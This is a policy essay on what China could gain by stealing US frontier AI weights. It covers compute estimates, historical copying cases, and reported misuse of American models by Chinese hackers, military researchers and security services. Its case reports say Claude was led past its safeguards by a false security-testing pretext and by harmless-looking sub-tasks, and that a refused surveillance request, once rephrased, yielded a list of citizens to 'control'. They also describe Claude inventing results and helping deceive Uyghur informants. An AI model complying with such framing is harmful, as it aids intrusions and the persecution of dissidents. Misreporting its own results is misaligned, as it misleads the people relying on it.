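Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping distillation. Anthropic would profit from both measures. If its forecast is right, slowing China would also make US models more worth stealing, because a theft when the US lead is 18 months, the middle of that range, would bring China more than six times the gain of a theft when the lead is seven months.

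The calculation treats every month of lead as equally useful, which isn't always true. If a model is the first that can do something important, such as reliably break into well-defended computers, even a short period of sole possession could matter a great deal. With enough chips, the thief could also train the stolen model further and keep it ahead for longer.

### How many chips does China have?

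Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips that would provide the same arithmetic speed. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria estimated that the chips China had made, bought, smuggled or rented abroad by the spring of 2026 totaled about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Zakaria was confident only that this estimate was within a factor of ten of the true figure.

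A colleague, Nick Corvino, independently reached the same total by estimating how much work Chinese AI systems do. The agreement is only limited support for the total, because ChinaTalk had to guess that only 20% of China's AI chips are busy at any moment. Corvino's plausible range of 10% to 30% would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

The Institute for Progress puts China's stock higher, at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about a million of them in foreign data centres, and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews. Some of the difference may be due to growth, because its study is more recent and the world's stock of AI chips is growing fast. By either estimate, China has millions.

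The United States has far more AI computing power than China. About 72% of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues, a ratio of about seven to one. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in compute for training at about 16 to one. The first ratio leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the second leaves out chips used to serve customers.

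Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis that Anthropic cites. ServerNews reports that Epoch AI has a similar estimate for 2026 and attributes the gap to a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need.

Comparing chips by arithmetic speed also overstates how good Chinese chips are. Huawei's 910C is slightly worse for training than Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip made for the Chinese market, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. And China's chips are spread among competing companies, so no single project can use them all unless the government takes them over.

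Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest Chinese sites. Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate how much heat its cooling equipment could remove, and from that its electricity use and number of chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports the estimate as about 113,000 Huawei chips, equal to 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Tennessee.

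### What 100 chips can do, and what 100,000 can

A spy agency with a stolen model would need enough chips to hold it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fills 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's setup for running it used at least 64 chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. A stolen American model of similar size would need about as many, so 100 chips is a realistic minimum for a working copy with some room to spare.

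Those chips could run many AI agents at once, each a copy of the model working on its own task. If each chip generates 1,000 tokens a second and each agent needs 50, one chip supports 20 agents. Both numbers are assumptions, and a very large model on poor chips might generate only a tenth as many tokens a second.

| Chips | Agents at 1,000 tokens per second per chip | Agents at 100 tokens per second per chip |
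|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 81,000 (about the size of Horinger) | 1.6 million | 162,000 |
| 100,000 | 2 million | 200,000 |

For an intelligence agency, 2,000 AI agents is a large addition to the staff. They could read stolen documents or look for software flaws day and night. Chip scarcity would hardly limit an operation of this size, because it would need only 100 of China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 0.004%. Under the slower assumption, those chips would still run 200 agents, and the agency could get back to 2,000 by finding another 900 chips.

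Using the stolen model across the whole economy would be harder. China has more than 700 million workers, so two million agents would be fewer than one for every 350 workers. ChinaTalk estimates that all of China's current AI services, from chatbots to video generation and surveillance, need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. China would have to take the 100,000 chips for the stolen model from existing users or from training, and would gain only the difference between the stolen model and the Chinese one it replaced. Wide use would also make the theft much harder to keep secret.

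Automated research needs chips both to run many agents and to run the experiments those agents design. American labs have the same need but far more chips.

### What the weights leave out

AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains that a company that downloads an open-weight model can adapt it to a special task, sometimes in hours on one chip, but can't reproduce it without the training data and code. The same would be true for China if it stole a model's weights.

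Stolen weights would be harder to run than published ones. A published model comes with instructions for how its numbers fit together, which a thief might not get. Experienced engineers could probably reconstruct the design, since the arrangement of the numbers reveals a lot about it. They would also need software to divide the model among dozens of chips and keep them all busy. If the original ran on Google's or Amazon's own chips, they would have to adapt it to Nvidia's or Huawei's. Chinese engineers have practice at this kind of work. DeepSeek, for example, is now moving its software from Nvidia's platform to Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware. Adapting a stolen model might take them weeks, but they would probably succeed.

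Building a successor to a stolen model is much harder. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training will take up 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, compared with 5% in early 2024. Post-training depends on specialised data and on practice environments, which are simulated tasks that a model attempts and is scored on. The weights contain what the model learned in these environments, but not the environments themselves. Qian judges China's industry for such data to be at a very early stage. DeepSeek also had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, so it had fewer people to rediscover what a larger lab had found by trial and error.

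The thief could recover part of this knowledge by distilling the stolen model. No provider could cut off access or hide the reasoning traces, and the thief could also see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, which companies usually withhold.

A hundred chips running the stolen model at 1,000 tokens a second each would generate about 8.6 billion tokens a day, more than the estimated 6.4 billion that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. The Chinese state could therefore keep the stolen weights on its own machines and quietly give the model's answers to Chinese companies. The companies would still need their own chips to train on those answers, but the theft could improve many Chinese models without any company holding the weights.

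### Warships, fighters, bombers and bombs

The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that modern weapons are very hard to copy. Germany needed only a few years to match Britain's new Dreadnought battleships before the First World War, but a century later China struggled to match the American F-22 fighter despite extensive cyber espionage.

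Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts that a small error in one can cause trouble in several others. Much of the knowledge needed to solve such problems is tacit: experienced people have it but can't fully write it down. It also lies in how an organisation's teams work together. An imitator with stolen blueprints still lacks the teams, laboratories, test facilities and suppliers.

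This argument applies well to training a frontier model but badly to running one. To train a model, engineers must keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months and decide which of many promising ideas will still work at a larger scale. A stolen weights file is more like a finished aircraft than a blueprint, and anyone with suitable chips can duplicate it at almost no cost. Chinese labs already build and run models of more than a terabyte, so they have the organisation and skills to operate a stolen one. The imitators that Gilli and Gilli studied lacked that kind of experience.

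The best-known case of successful theft is the first Soviet atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years. It did not save more time because the programme was also short of uranium.

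The information Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets about the atomic bomb resembles algorithmic secrets more than weights. Capable Soviet physicists learned from it which approach worked and avoided some dead ends, but they still had to make the plutonium and build the bomb. The comparison suggests that stolen methods help most when the thief already has good scientists, as China does, and help less when the project is short of something physical, as the Soviets were of uranium and China is of chips.

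The Soviet copying of the B-29 bomber, which produced the Tu-4, is a closer parallel to stealing weights. In 1944, three American B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. Stalin kept them and, the following year, ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29. Engineers took one aircraft apart and measured its pieces, while factories across the country learned to make materials and instruments they had never made. The copy first flew in May 1947 and entered service in 1949. By 1951, Soviet-built jet fighters over Korea were shooting down so many B-29s that the United States stopped sending them on daylight raids.

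Stolen weights would bring benefits faster than the Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber, but would probably leave China with less lasting knowledge. Soviet industry took years to copy the B-29, and the Tu-4 was ageing by the time it was ready. A computer would copy weights in hours, so a stolen model would still be close to the frontier when China first used it. But taking the B-29 apart taught Soviet factories how to build large modern aircraft, and that knowledge outlasted the Tu-4. Examining weights teaches much less about how to train a model.

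### A model that can do AI research

Stolen weights would help China more if the model could do the work of AI researchers. The model would then have some of the tacit skill that China lacked, and China could use it to help work out how to train a better one.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues in April 2025, describes such a theft. A model called Agent-2 triples the speed of research into better algorithms at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In February 2027 Chinese spies copy the model's weights. A monitoring system detects the transfer too late, and the White House responds by approving cyberattacks on the Chinese project. China stays in the race but remains behind, largely because it has fewer chips. The scenario illustrates how a theft might happen, but it can't show that one is likely.

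The scenario's premise has become more plausible since then. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All of the update's contributors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

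A made-up example shows why this kind of theft would be worth more. Suppose a research model triples an American lab's speed, so that the lab makes 18 months of ordinary progress in six months. Its Chinese rival starts seven months behind in its methods, works at ordinary speed, and can't train such a model itself within the six months. If the rival steals the research model, it can only double its speed, because it has fewer chips. If it steals the American lab's algorithmic secrets, its methods catch up at once but its speed stays the same.

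| What the rival steals | Gap in methods at the start | Gap after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 months | 19 months |
| Weights | 7 months | 13 months |
| Algorithmic secrets | None | 12 months |
| Both | None | 6 months |

Stealing the weights gains the rival nothing on the first day, but half a year later the gain equals six months of ordinary progress and is still growing. By then, an ordinary stolen model would have lost most of its advantage. Stealing the secrets gains seven months of progress immediately, and stealing both gains 13. Even with both, the rival falls behind again because it has fewer chips.

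China's gain from stolen weights would stop growing once it had a research model of its own. CFR suggests that the gap between the two countries may already be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models. If so, China would need longer to build its own research model, and a stolen one would help it for longer.

Assuming that the rival's speed would double may be too generous. Suppose its researchers spend 60% of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Even if the agents did everything else instantly, research would go only about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6), unless the agents also found ways to learn more from each experiment. Anthropic argues that more chips lead to better algorithms because a lab with more chips can test more ideas. On that view, a stolen research model would help China less than it helps its American owner, and China's chip shortage would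 protect part of the American lead even after a theft.

Skilled agents might get around some of that limit by running smaller experiments or dropping bad ideas earlier. Nobody knows how much this would help. The answer matters more to the value of stolen research weights than any estimate of the present gap, because it determines whether the thief's progress depends mostly on the model or on chips.

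Stolen algorithmic secrets are worth most to a country short of chips. A method that halves the compute needed to train a model helps with training as much as doubling the number of chips, and China could keep using it after the stolen weights were out of date. Gilli and Gilli's argument partly applies here, because a lab has to understand a method and fit it into its own system, but Chinese labs are close enough to the frontier to do that quickly. Secrets also lose value as researchers publish, change jobs or rediscover the same ideas. In the long run, China would probably gain more from the methods than from the weights of an ordinary frontier model, but it would want both if the model automated research.

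## How could China use US AI against US security interests?

Chinese hackers, police units and weapons researchers have already used American AI models, mostly for work that Chinese models could also do. A stolen frontier model with its safeguards removed would most help spies attacking well-defended networks, and possibly codebreakers. It would add much less to surveillance and propaganda, where cheaper models are good enough.

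### The hacking campaign that Claude ran

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Two months later it reported that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used the tool to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. As many as four of the attacks succeeded, according to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*. Anthropic said the hackers had not breached any part of the US government, but would not say whether they had tried.

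The hackers told Claude it was testing the organisations' security on their behalf, and split the attack into small steps that each looked harmless. Claude scanned networks, wrote code to exploit flaws, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people approved or redirected it at a few points. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) reports that Claude also invented some passwords, so the hackers could not simply trust its results. The article repeats Anthropic's claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second, which the company soon corrected to thousands of requests, often several per second.

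Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state was behind the campaign. But no independent agency had confirmed this when the report came out, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, praised the disclosure but asked how Anthropic had identified the attackers and which organisations they had attacked. The Chinese embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation". Anthropic could see the requests on its own servers, so its account of what Claude did is more reliable than its account of who directed the campaign.

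Claude was probably a better tool for this job than any Chinese model at the time. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones. The hackers also deceived Claude even though they could have downloaded a model and removed its restrictions. Still, they used ordinary network scanners and password crackers. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* concludes that American models had made hacking more efficient without making new kinds of attack possible. With a weaker model, the same group would probably have needed more people or attacked fewer targets.

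Another group did more original vulnerability research. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes Chinese-speaking hackers, probably based in Changsha, who targeted about 50 organisations. At least two were undergraduates, and one was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. They had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws (zero-days) in security software and network equipment, and one of these searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Another 13 agents collected public material, including from US military websites. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not say that the state directed it. The group automated its attacks on foreign governments' systems, but concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China.

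### Artex and the breaches of US agencies

In July 2026 a Chinese engineer published Artex, a free program for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Artex doesn't include an AI model, so the user connects it to one and gives it a target and a goal. A "planner" agent reviews the findings about the target so far and issues a short instruction. "Worker" agents carry it out with standard hacking tools and record what they find, and the planner then chooses the next step.

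Artex runs on any language model, including versions with the safeguards removed, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, a Japanese summary of Microsoft's analysis. The engineer withdrew the program in October after hackers abused it, but copies kept spreading. By November, Microsoft had seen several Chinese and North Korean state groups using it, including Salt Typhoon, which had earlier broken into American telephone companies (Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026)). Chinese hackers tend to adopt new tools early, according to a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank (Constantin (2026), *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*).

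On 4 December the *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China had probably used Artex to breach several US agencies. Officials were quite confident that China-linked hackers had entered an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse public information, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). They also suspected Chinese hackers of using Artex against the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. The Associated Press reported that the CIA breach involved no classified information, and investigators have not established whether the hackers obtained anything especially sensitive (Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*). China's embassy called the accusations politically motivated disinformation.

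Nobody has publicly identified the AI model behind these breaches. The best clue comes from an FBI alert of 13 November, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Researchers examined some attackers' Artex systems and found that Chinese models were the most common. DeepSeek's Flash models were used most because they were capable and cheap, and had no noticeable guardrails against requests presented as penetration testing. But the alert did not connect Artex to the breached agencies or blame China.

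Some Artex users rely on American models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, CrowdStrike found an attacker using Artex alongside Claude against South Korean financial companies. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that this attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. Amazon also caught hackers using Artex to steal access keys for AI models, then using those keys to search for more.

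The agency breaches are therefore not a known case of China using American AI against the United States. If the hackers used DeepSeek, as seems most likely, the breaches are evidence that China can already get into American government systems with its own AI, which weakens the argument that keeping US models from China would stop such attacks.

Artex is fast, but Microsoft found no new attack techniques in it (Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*). It makes many attempts to exploit known flaws that its targets have not fixed (Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*). In one October campaign, a group aligned with the Chinese state tried more than 151,000 times to log in to 327 accounts and failed every time (Pplware's *O que é o Artex?*). In other cases, hackers went from choosing a target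 to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

All this activity is easy to notice. According to Help Net Security, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says such tools gain speed by being less stealthy, but warns that developers may build stealthier ones.

### What hackers would gain from a stolen model

Chinese state hackers don't always choose the most capable model. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI (The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*). They generally preferred DeepSeek to Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model that anyone can download, because Kimi K3 cost too much to run. TeamT5's chief analyst said hackers also wanted to use Western models, but that getting past those models' guardrails took much more effort.

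One seller of hacking software turned to ChatGPT while it was attacking a think tank in the West. The company had copied a Signal messaging database from a think tank employee's computer, and it asked ChatGPT to help build software to decrypt the database.

If China stole a frontier model's weights, it could get around the model's guardrails, but the model would still be expensive to run. DeepSeek would remain the better choice for sending millions of log-in attempts to badly defended networks. A spy agency would save the stolen model for targets that cheaper models can't break into.

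Chinese AI systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive hacking, according to the CNAS report *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026). Remler wants officials to judge Chinese models by what they can do, whether or not American ones are better. That is a sensible way to assess the danger from Chinese AI as a whole, but the better Chinese models already are at hacking, the less China would gain in that area by stealing American ones.

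In tests that *Wired* reported in November 2026, open-weight Chinese models came close to the leading closed models at hacking. But in July, Kimi K3 had failed completely at the much harder task of taking over the Chrome browser, which the best American models often managed.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published by the UK AI Security Institute on 1 December, describes tests on a simulated company network that the institute built with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, and did original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

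The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards. An ordinary customer can't do that, but someone who stole the weights could, so this condition is realistic for judging the danger of theft.

If the result holds up against live defenders, a difference of one or two model generations can turn an attack that always fails into one that always succeeds. A seven-month lead would then matter far more than average test scores suggest. During those months, China's hackers could use a US model to enter some networks that they couldn't enter with any Chinese model. They could also attack more of these networks at once than their human experts have time for. China's best hackers already break into hard targets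 without a frontier model, as the theft of the State Department's emails showed, so a US model would mainly let them run more of these operations.

### Breaking encryption

Encryption makes messages unreadable to anyone without the right key. Most methods in wide use are safe only because nobody knows how to solve the mathematical problems behind them quickly enough. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. A joint statement by the NSA and other US officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread.

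Outsiders can't tell how serious this is without knowing which methods are affected. A discovery can be important to mathematicians but useless for spying. If a new technique made it a million times easier to guess a 128-bit key, a common length, an attacker would still face about 3 × 10^32 possibilities. Trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about ten trillion years.

If one of the discoveries leads to a practical attack, China might not need the model that found it. A proof or an algorithm can fit into a short document, which is much easier to steal than weights. The weights would help find the next weakness, although that could take a lot of computing time and good mathematicians to guide the search.

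Codebreaking is unusual because it can expose past communications: a spy agency can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, when somebody finds a way to break the encryption. Switching to stronger encryption protects only new messages. A theft could therefore do lasting damage even if Chinese researchers would have made the same discovery a few months later, because the United States could have used those months to move its most sensitive communications to safer methods. The potential harm is larger than in any other domain, but the public evidence consists of little more than the NSA's warning.

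### Weapons and war planning

The clearest evidence of hostile intent is that a researcher used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences. Anthropic links the researcher to Chinese research institutions, including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. The software calculates what an enemy's radars can detect, estimates how well jamming would work, ranks targets by value and vulnerability, and assigns jamming flights to them over several days. It covers American Patriot and THAAD missile defences. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar, missile batteries and major air bases.

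Claude wrote the software and improved it through 12 versions. The PLA has its own specialists in radar and jamming, so Claude probably helped mainly by speeding up the programming. The user also connected the software to a second AI model on an internal network. Anthropic's ban stopped further work with Claude, but the user could keep running the finished software.

Another user, apparently working with a Chinese defence manufacturer, wanted to sell an anti-torpedo system to the Chinese navy. Claude helped write the specification for the system's fire control, which determines how to aim and when to fire at an incoming torpedo, and wrote parts of the software. It also drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages and criticised each version as a hostile reviewer would. A three-person team used Claude to study American microwave weapons for shooting down drone swarms and to look for the supplier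 of a key component. The team worked from public sources and wrote briefings for senior Chinese leaders.

Those projects combined the users' existing expertise with a lot of writing and coding. A good Chinese model could do much of that work today, perhaps with more corrections. The users evidently thought Claude was worth evading Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers, but nobody has measured how much time Claude saved them.

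Chinese military researchers have also used American models to train their own. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) summarises a review by Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation of more than 80 Chinese papers and patent applications. PLA Unit 96941 distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into a small model that summarises sensitive military source code on the PLA's own networks. Researchers at the North University of China used Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a system that monitors social media. A team at the National University of Defense Technology shrank an American image-processing model to run on drones, where it helps with navigation and aiming weapons.

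An earlier case involved Llama, the model family whose weights Meta gives away. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. Meta said the researchers did not have permission and that one outdated American model hardly mattered, given how much China was spending on AI.

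Meta had a commercial reason to play the case down, but it was probably right that the effect was small. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and Claude 3 Haiku from early 2024, and anyone can now download Chinese models that are much better than either. American models may have helped more when the researchers began, since there were fewer good alternatives then. The papers do show that Chinese military institutions will use American AI when it suits them, and that they want models small enough to run on their own machines.

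Stealing a US frontier model would let the PLA run it privately, which is one of the main benefits it would gain. At present, its researchers have to choose between using the best model and keeping their use secret.

| Way of getting a model | Capability | Safeguards | Can an American company see the work? | Could Washington cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert account with a US company | Best on sale | On, unless the user gets around them | Yes | Yes |
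| Chinese open-weight model | Some months behind | Weak or removable | No | No |
| Stolen US weights | Best at the time of the theft | Removable | No | No |

With stolen weights, Chinese weapons designers could give a frontier model their classified test results and ask it to find faults. Anthropic reports that successive models are steadily improving on simulated weapons tasks, such as engineering a drone to hit a moving target. But a missile programme also needs materials, factories and test flights, which a better model can't replace. For most weapons, stolen weights would shorten software and planning work by some months but barely change the rest of the schedule.

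Anthropic also described five cases of biological research that could help someone make weapons. It withheld the names of the countries involved, so the cases are not evidence for or against a Chinese programme.

### Surveillance and influence

Someone working for China's security services used Anthropic's Claude to look for informants among Uyghurs in Syria. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor. China keeps many Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, under heavy surveillance in its Xinjiang region, and it regards the Uyghur units in Syria's new army as terrorists. According to Anthropic, Claude sorted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and picked out people with money troubles or relatives still in Xinjiang. The user spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote the messages to potential informants in Syrian dialect and translated their replies as they arrived. It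 also advised on how to make the deception convincing.

Other accounts belonged to Chinese police and state security offices. One office had Claude write daily reports on dissidents abroad and asked it for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. A single operator at what seems to be a religious affairs intelligence desk used Claude to compile files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Taiwanese church leaders, including anything China might use to pressure them. Claude refused some requests, including one for help with a report on suppressing unrest, but after the user rephrased that request, it produced guidance naming ten private citizens for "control".

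A PLA-linked user uploaded video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to Moonshot's Kimi and asked whether one person under observation was behaving abnormally. Moonshot relayed the footage to Anthropic, but the user had not chosen an American model. The user was evidently content to give the job to a Chinese one, which suggests that the PLA does not depend on American models for such work.

Claude is fluent in Syrian Arabic, and the security services may not have been able to get that fluency easily from Chinese models. Translating news, sorting social media posts and filling in report templates are much easier, and hackers and police can use open-weight models for them without a foreign company monitoring their use. Such surveillance harms dissidents, including some who live in the United States and Canada. Its effect on US national security is smaller, unless the same methods help China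 recruit spies among American officials or engineers. The Syrian operation is a worrying precedent for such recruitment, because AI did the language work that normally limits how many people a spy service can approach.

There is less evidence of Chinese influence operations, which try to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. None of the nine operations that Anthropic described in September came from China, and most of their content reached few real people. However, the user who pursued Uyghurs in Syria planned to use bots and mass complaints against Uyghur journalists. In June 2025, OpenAI reported an operation, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to write social media posts and comments in several languages. A stolen model would write more polished propaganda and never refuse, but propagandists already have cheap models that write well, and they have more trouble getting people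 to read their propaganda than writing it.

### Spying, preparing for war, and fighting one

American officials often speak of AI being "used against" the United States without separating espionage from attack. Nearly all the documented hacking is espionage. Gulf News reports that President Trump dismissed the breaches of December 2026 by saying "We spy on China, they spy on us." Spying can do serious damage, but governments expect it of one another. A stolen model would probably first lead to more spying, with AI agents breaking into more networks and reading more of what they took.

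China's preparation for a war over Taiwan is more dangerous, and a stolen model could help it in lasting ways. Volt Typhoon stayed in some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. If a stolen model found ten unknown flaws in the equipment such networks use, hackers could keep using each flaw until someone discovered and fixed it, and could stay in the networks they had entered, even though the model would be out of date within a year. Plans for attacking air defences also stay useful after the model that helped write them is out of date.

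During a war, stolen weights would have one clear advantage over covert accounts, because no American company could switch them off. But China would benefit from the model's superior abilities only if it stole the model shortly before the fighting. Suppose the chance of a war over Taiwan is 3% a year and the stolen model stays ahead of Chinese ones for seven months. The chance of war starting in those seven months would then be less than 2%. If war came later, China could use its own models, which would have caught up with the stolen one.

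The exception is a government that chooses when to fight. If Chinese leaders believed that a stolen model gave them a temporary advantage, they might be tempted to act before they lost it. Remler argues that AI could speed up military decisions enough to shift the balance over Taiwan. That is possible, but faster decisions help only if they are right, and in the hacking cases AI sometimes invented passwords and claimed successes that never happened. A commander would also need the missiles, aircraft and ships to carry out the decisions. It would be reckless to start a war relying on a model that had never been used in combat.

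### Deterrence and defence

The threat of retaliation has done little to stop Chinese espionage. It may have done more to prevent sabotage. The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had access to essential services for years, and there is no public record of it shutting any down, though it could equally have been saving that access for a war. Even if a stolen model improved China's chances of a successful attack, China would still risk American retaliation, including with AI at least as good as the stolen copy.

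AI may also weaken deterrence by making it harder to tell who is responsible for an attack. Washington can hardly threaten retaliation if it does not know whom to punish. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated operation as a sign that a state was behind it. Anthropic says that inference no longer works, because a lone activist or a small criminal gang can now run operations that once took a skilled team. Artex makes the problem worse because both spies and criminals use it.

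The United States has an advantage in defending against hacking because its companies have their models before a thief does. The company that built a model can use it to find any vulnerability a thief could later find with it, and report it to the people who can fix it. Anthropic gave approved organisations this kind of head start with Mythos Preview. It also used Claude to analyse the data from the 2025 hacking campaign.

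Finding flaws before an attacker does helps only if users install the fixes. Suppose a thief uses a stolen model to find 100 serious flaws in a widely used program, and the program's makers have already used the same model to find and fix 70 of them. If half of users have installed the fixes, the thief can use an average of 65 flaws against each user (the 30 unfixed flaws plus half of the other 70). If 90% have installed them, the average falls to 37. Faster updating would also weaken attacks that use cheap Chinese models, even if China never stole an American one.

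Defenders can exploit the weaknesses of AI attackers too. Microsoft recommends planting fake passwords, fake systems and even fake evidence that the attack has succeeded, so that the agent stops early, according to @IT. These traps work well against tools as careless as Artex, but a frontier model might detect some of them.

The US government is not well placed to organise this defence. CISA, the agency that helps other agencies and companies protect their networks, has lost many staff to job cuts and has gone nearly two years without a Senate-confirmed leader, according to The Straits Times. After the December breaches, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, called on the administration to rebuild the agency.

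## What happened when the US put two Claude models under export control?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. The shutdown briefly kept people in China from using the two models, but it did nothing to secure the weights. Chinese labs were also mostly copying other Claude models, which stayed on sale.

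### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

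On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday, 12 June, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Axios' source, the government gave the company 90 minutes at 1 p.m. to take both models down and would not explain the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

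Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. He told Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any other country or "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, so the order also applied to some of Anthropic's own staff.

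### Why Anthropic could not block only foreigners

An internet address shows roughly where a customer is, and a payment card shows which bank issued it, but neither shows nationality. Anthropic can't use either to distinguish a Canadian engineer in Seattle from an American colleague.

Business customers are even harder to check. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build models into internal tools and autonomous agents. Many requests therefore come from software, and Anthropic would need each customer to know the nationality of every employee and contractor whose work could trigger a request.

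With more time, Anthropic could have asked customers for passports. That would have stopped honest foreigners, but the resellers who supply Chinese labs already use false identities and stolen access keys, and Anthropic had barred customers in China even before the order. The people the US government most wanted to exclude were therefore the least likely to obey a nationality rule, and only a complete shutdown was sure to keep them out.

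### Is answering a question an export?

The Commerce Department imposed the controls through an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular activity. According to Just Security, the department has often sent such letters to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It can issue them quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the Claude letter had needed no review by other agencies (S&P Global, 2026).

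Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the order's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

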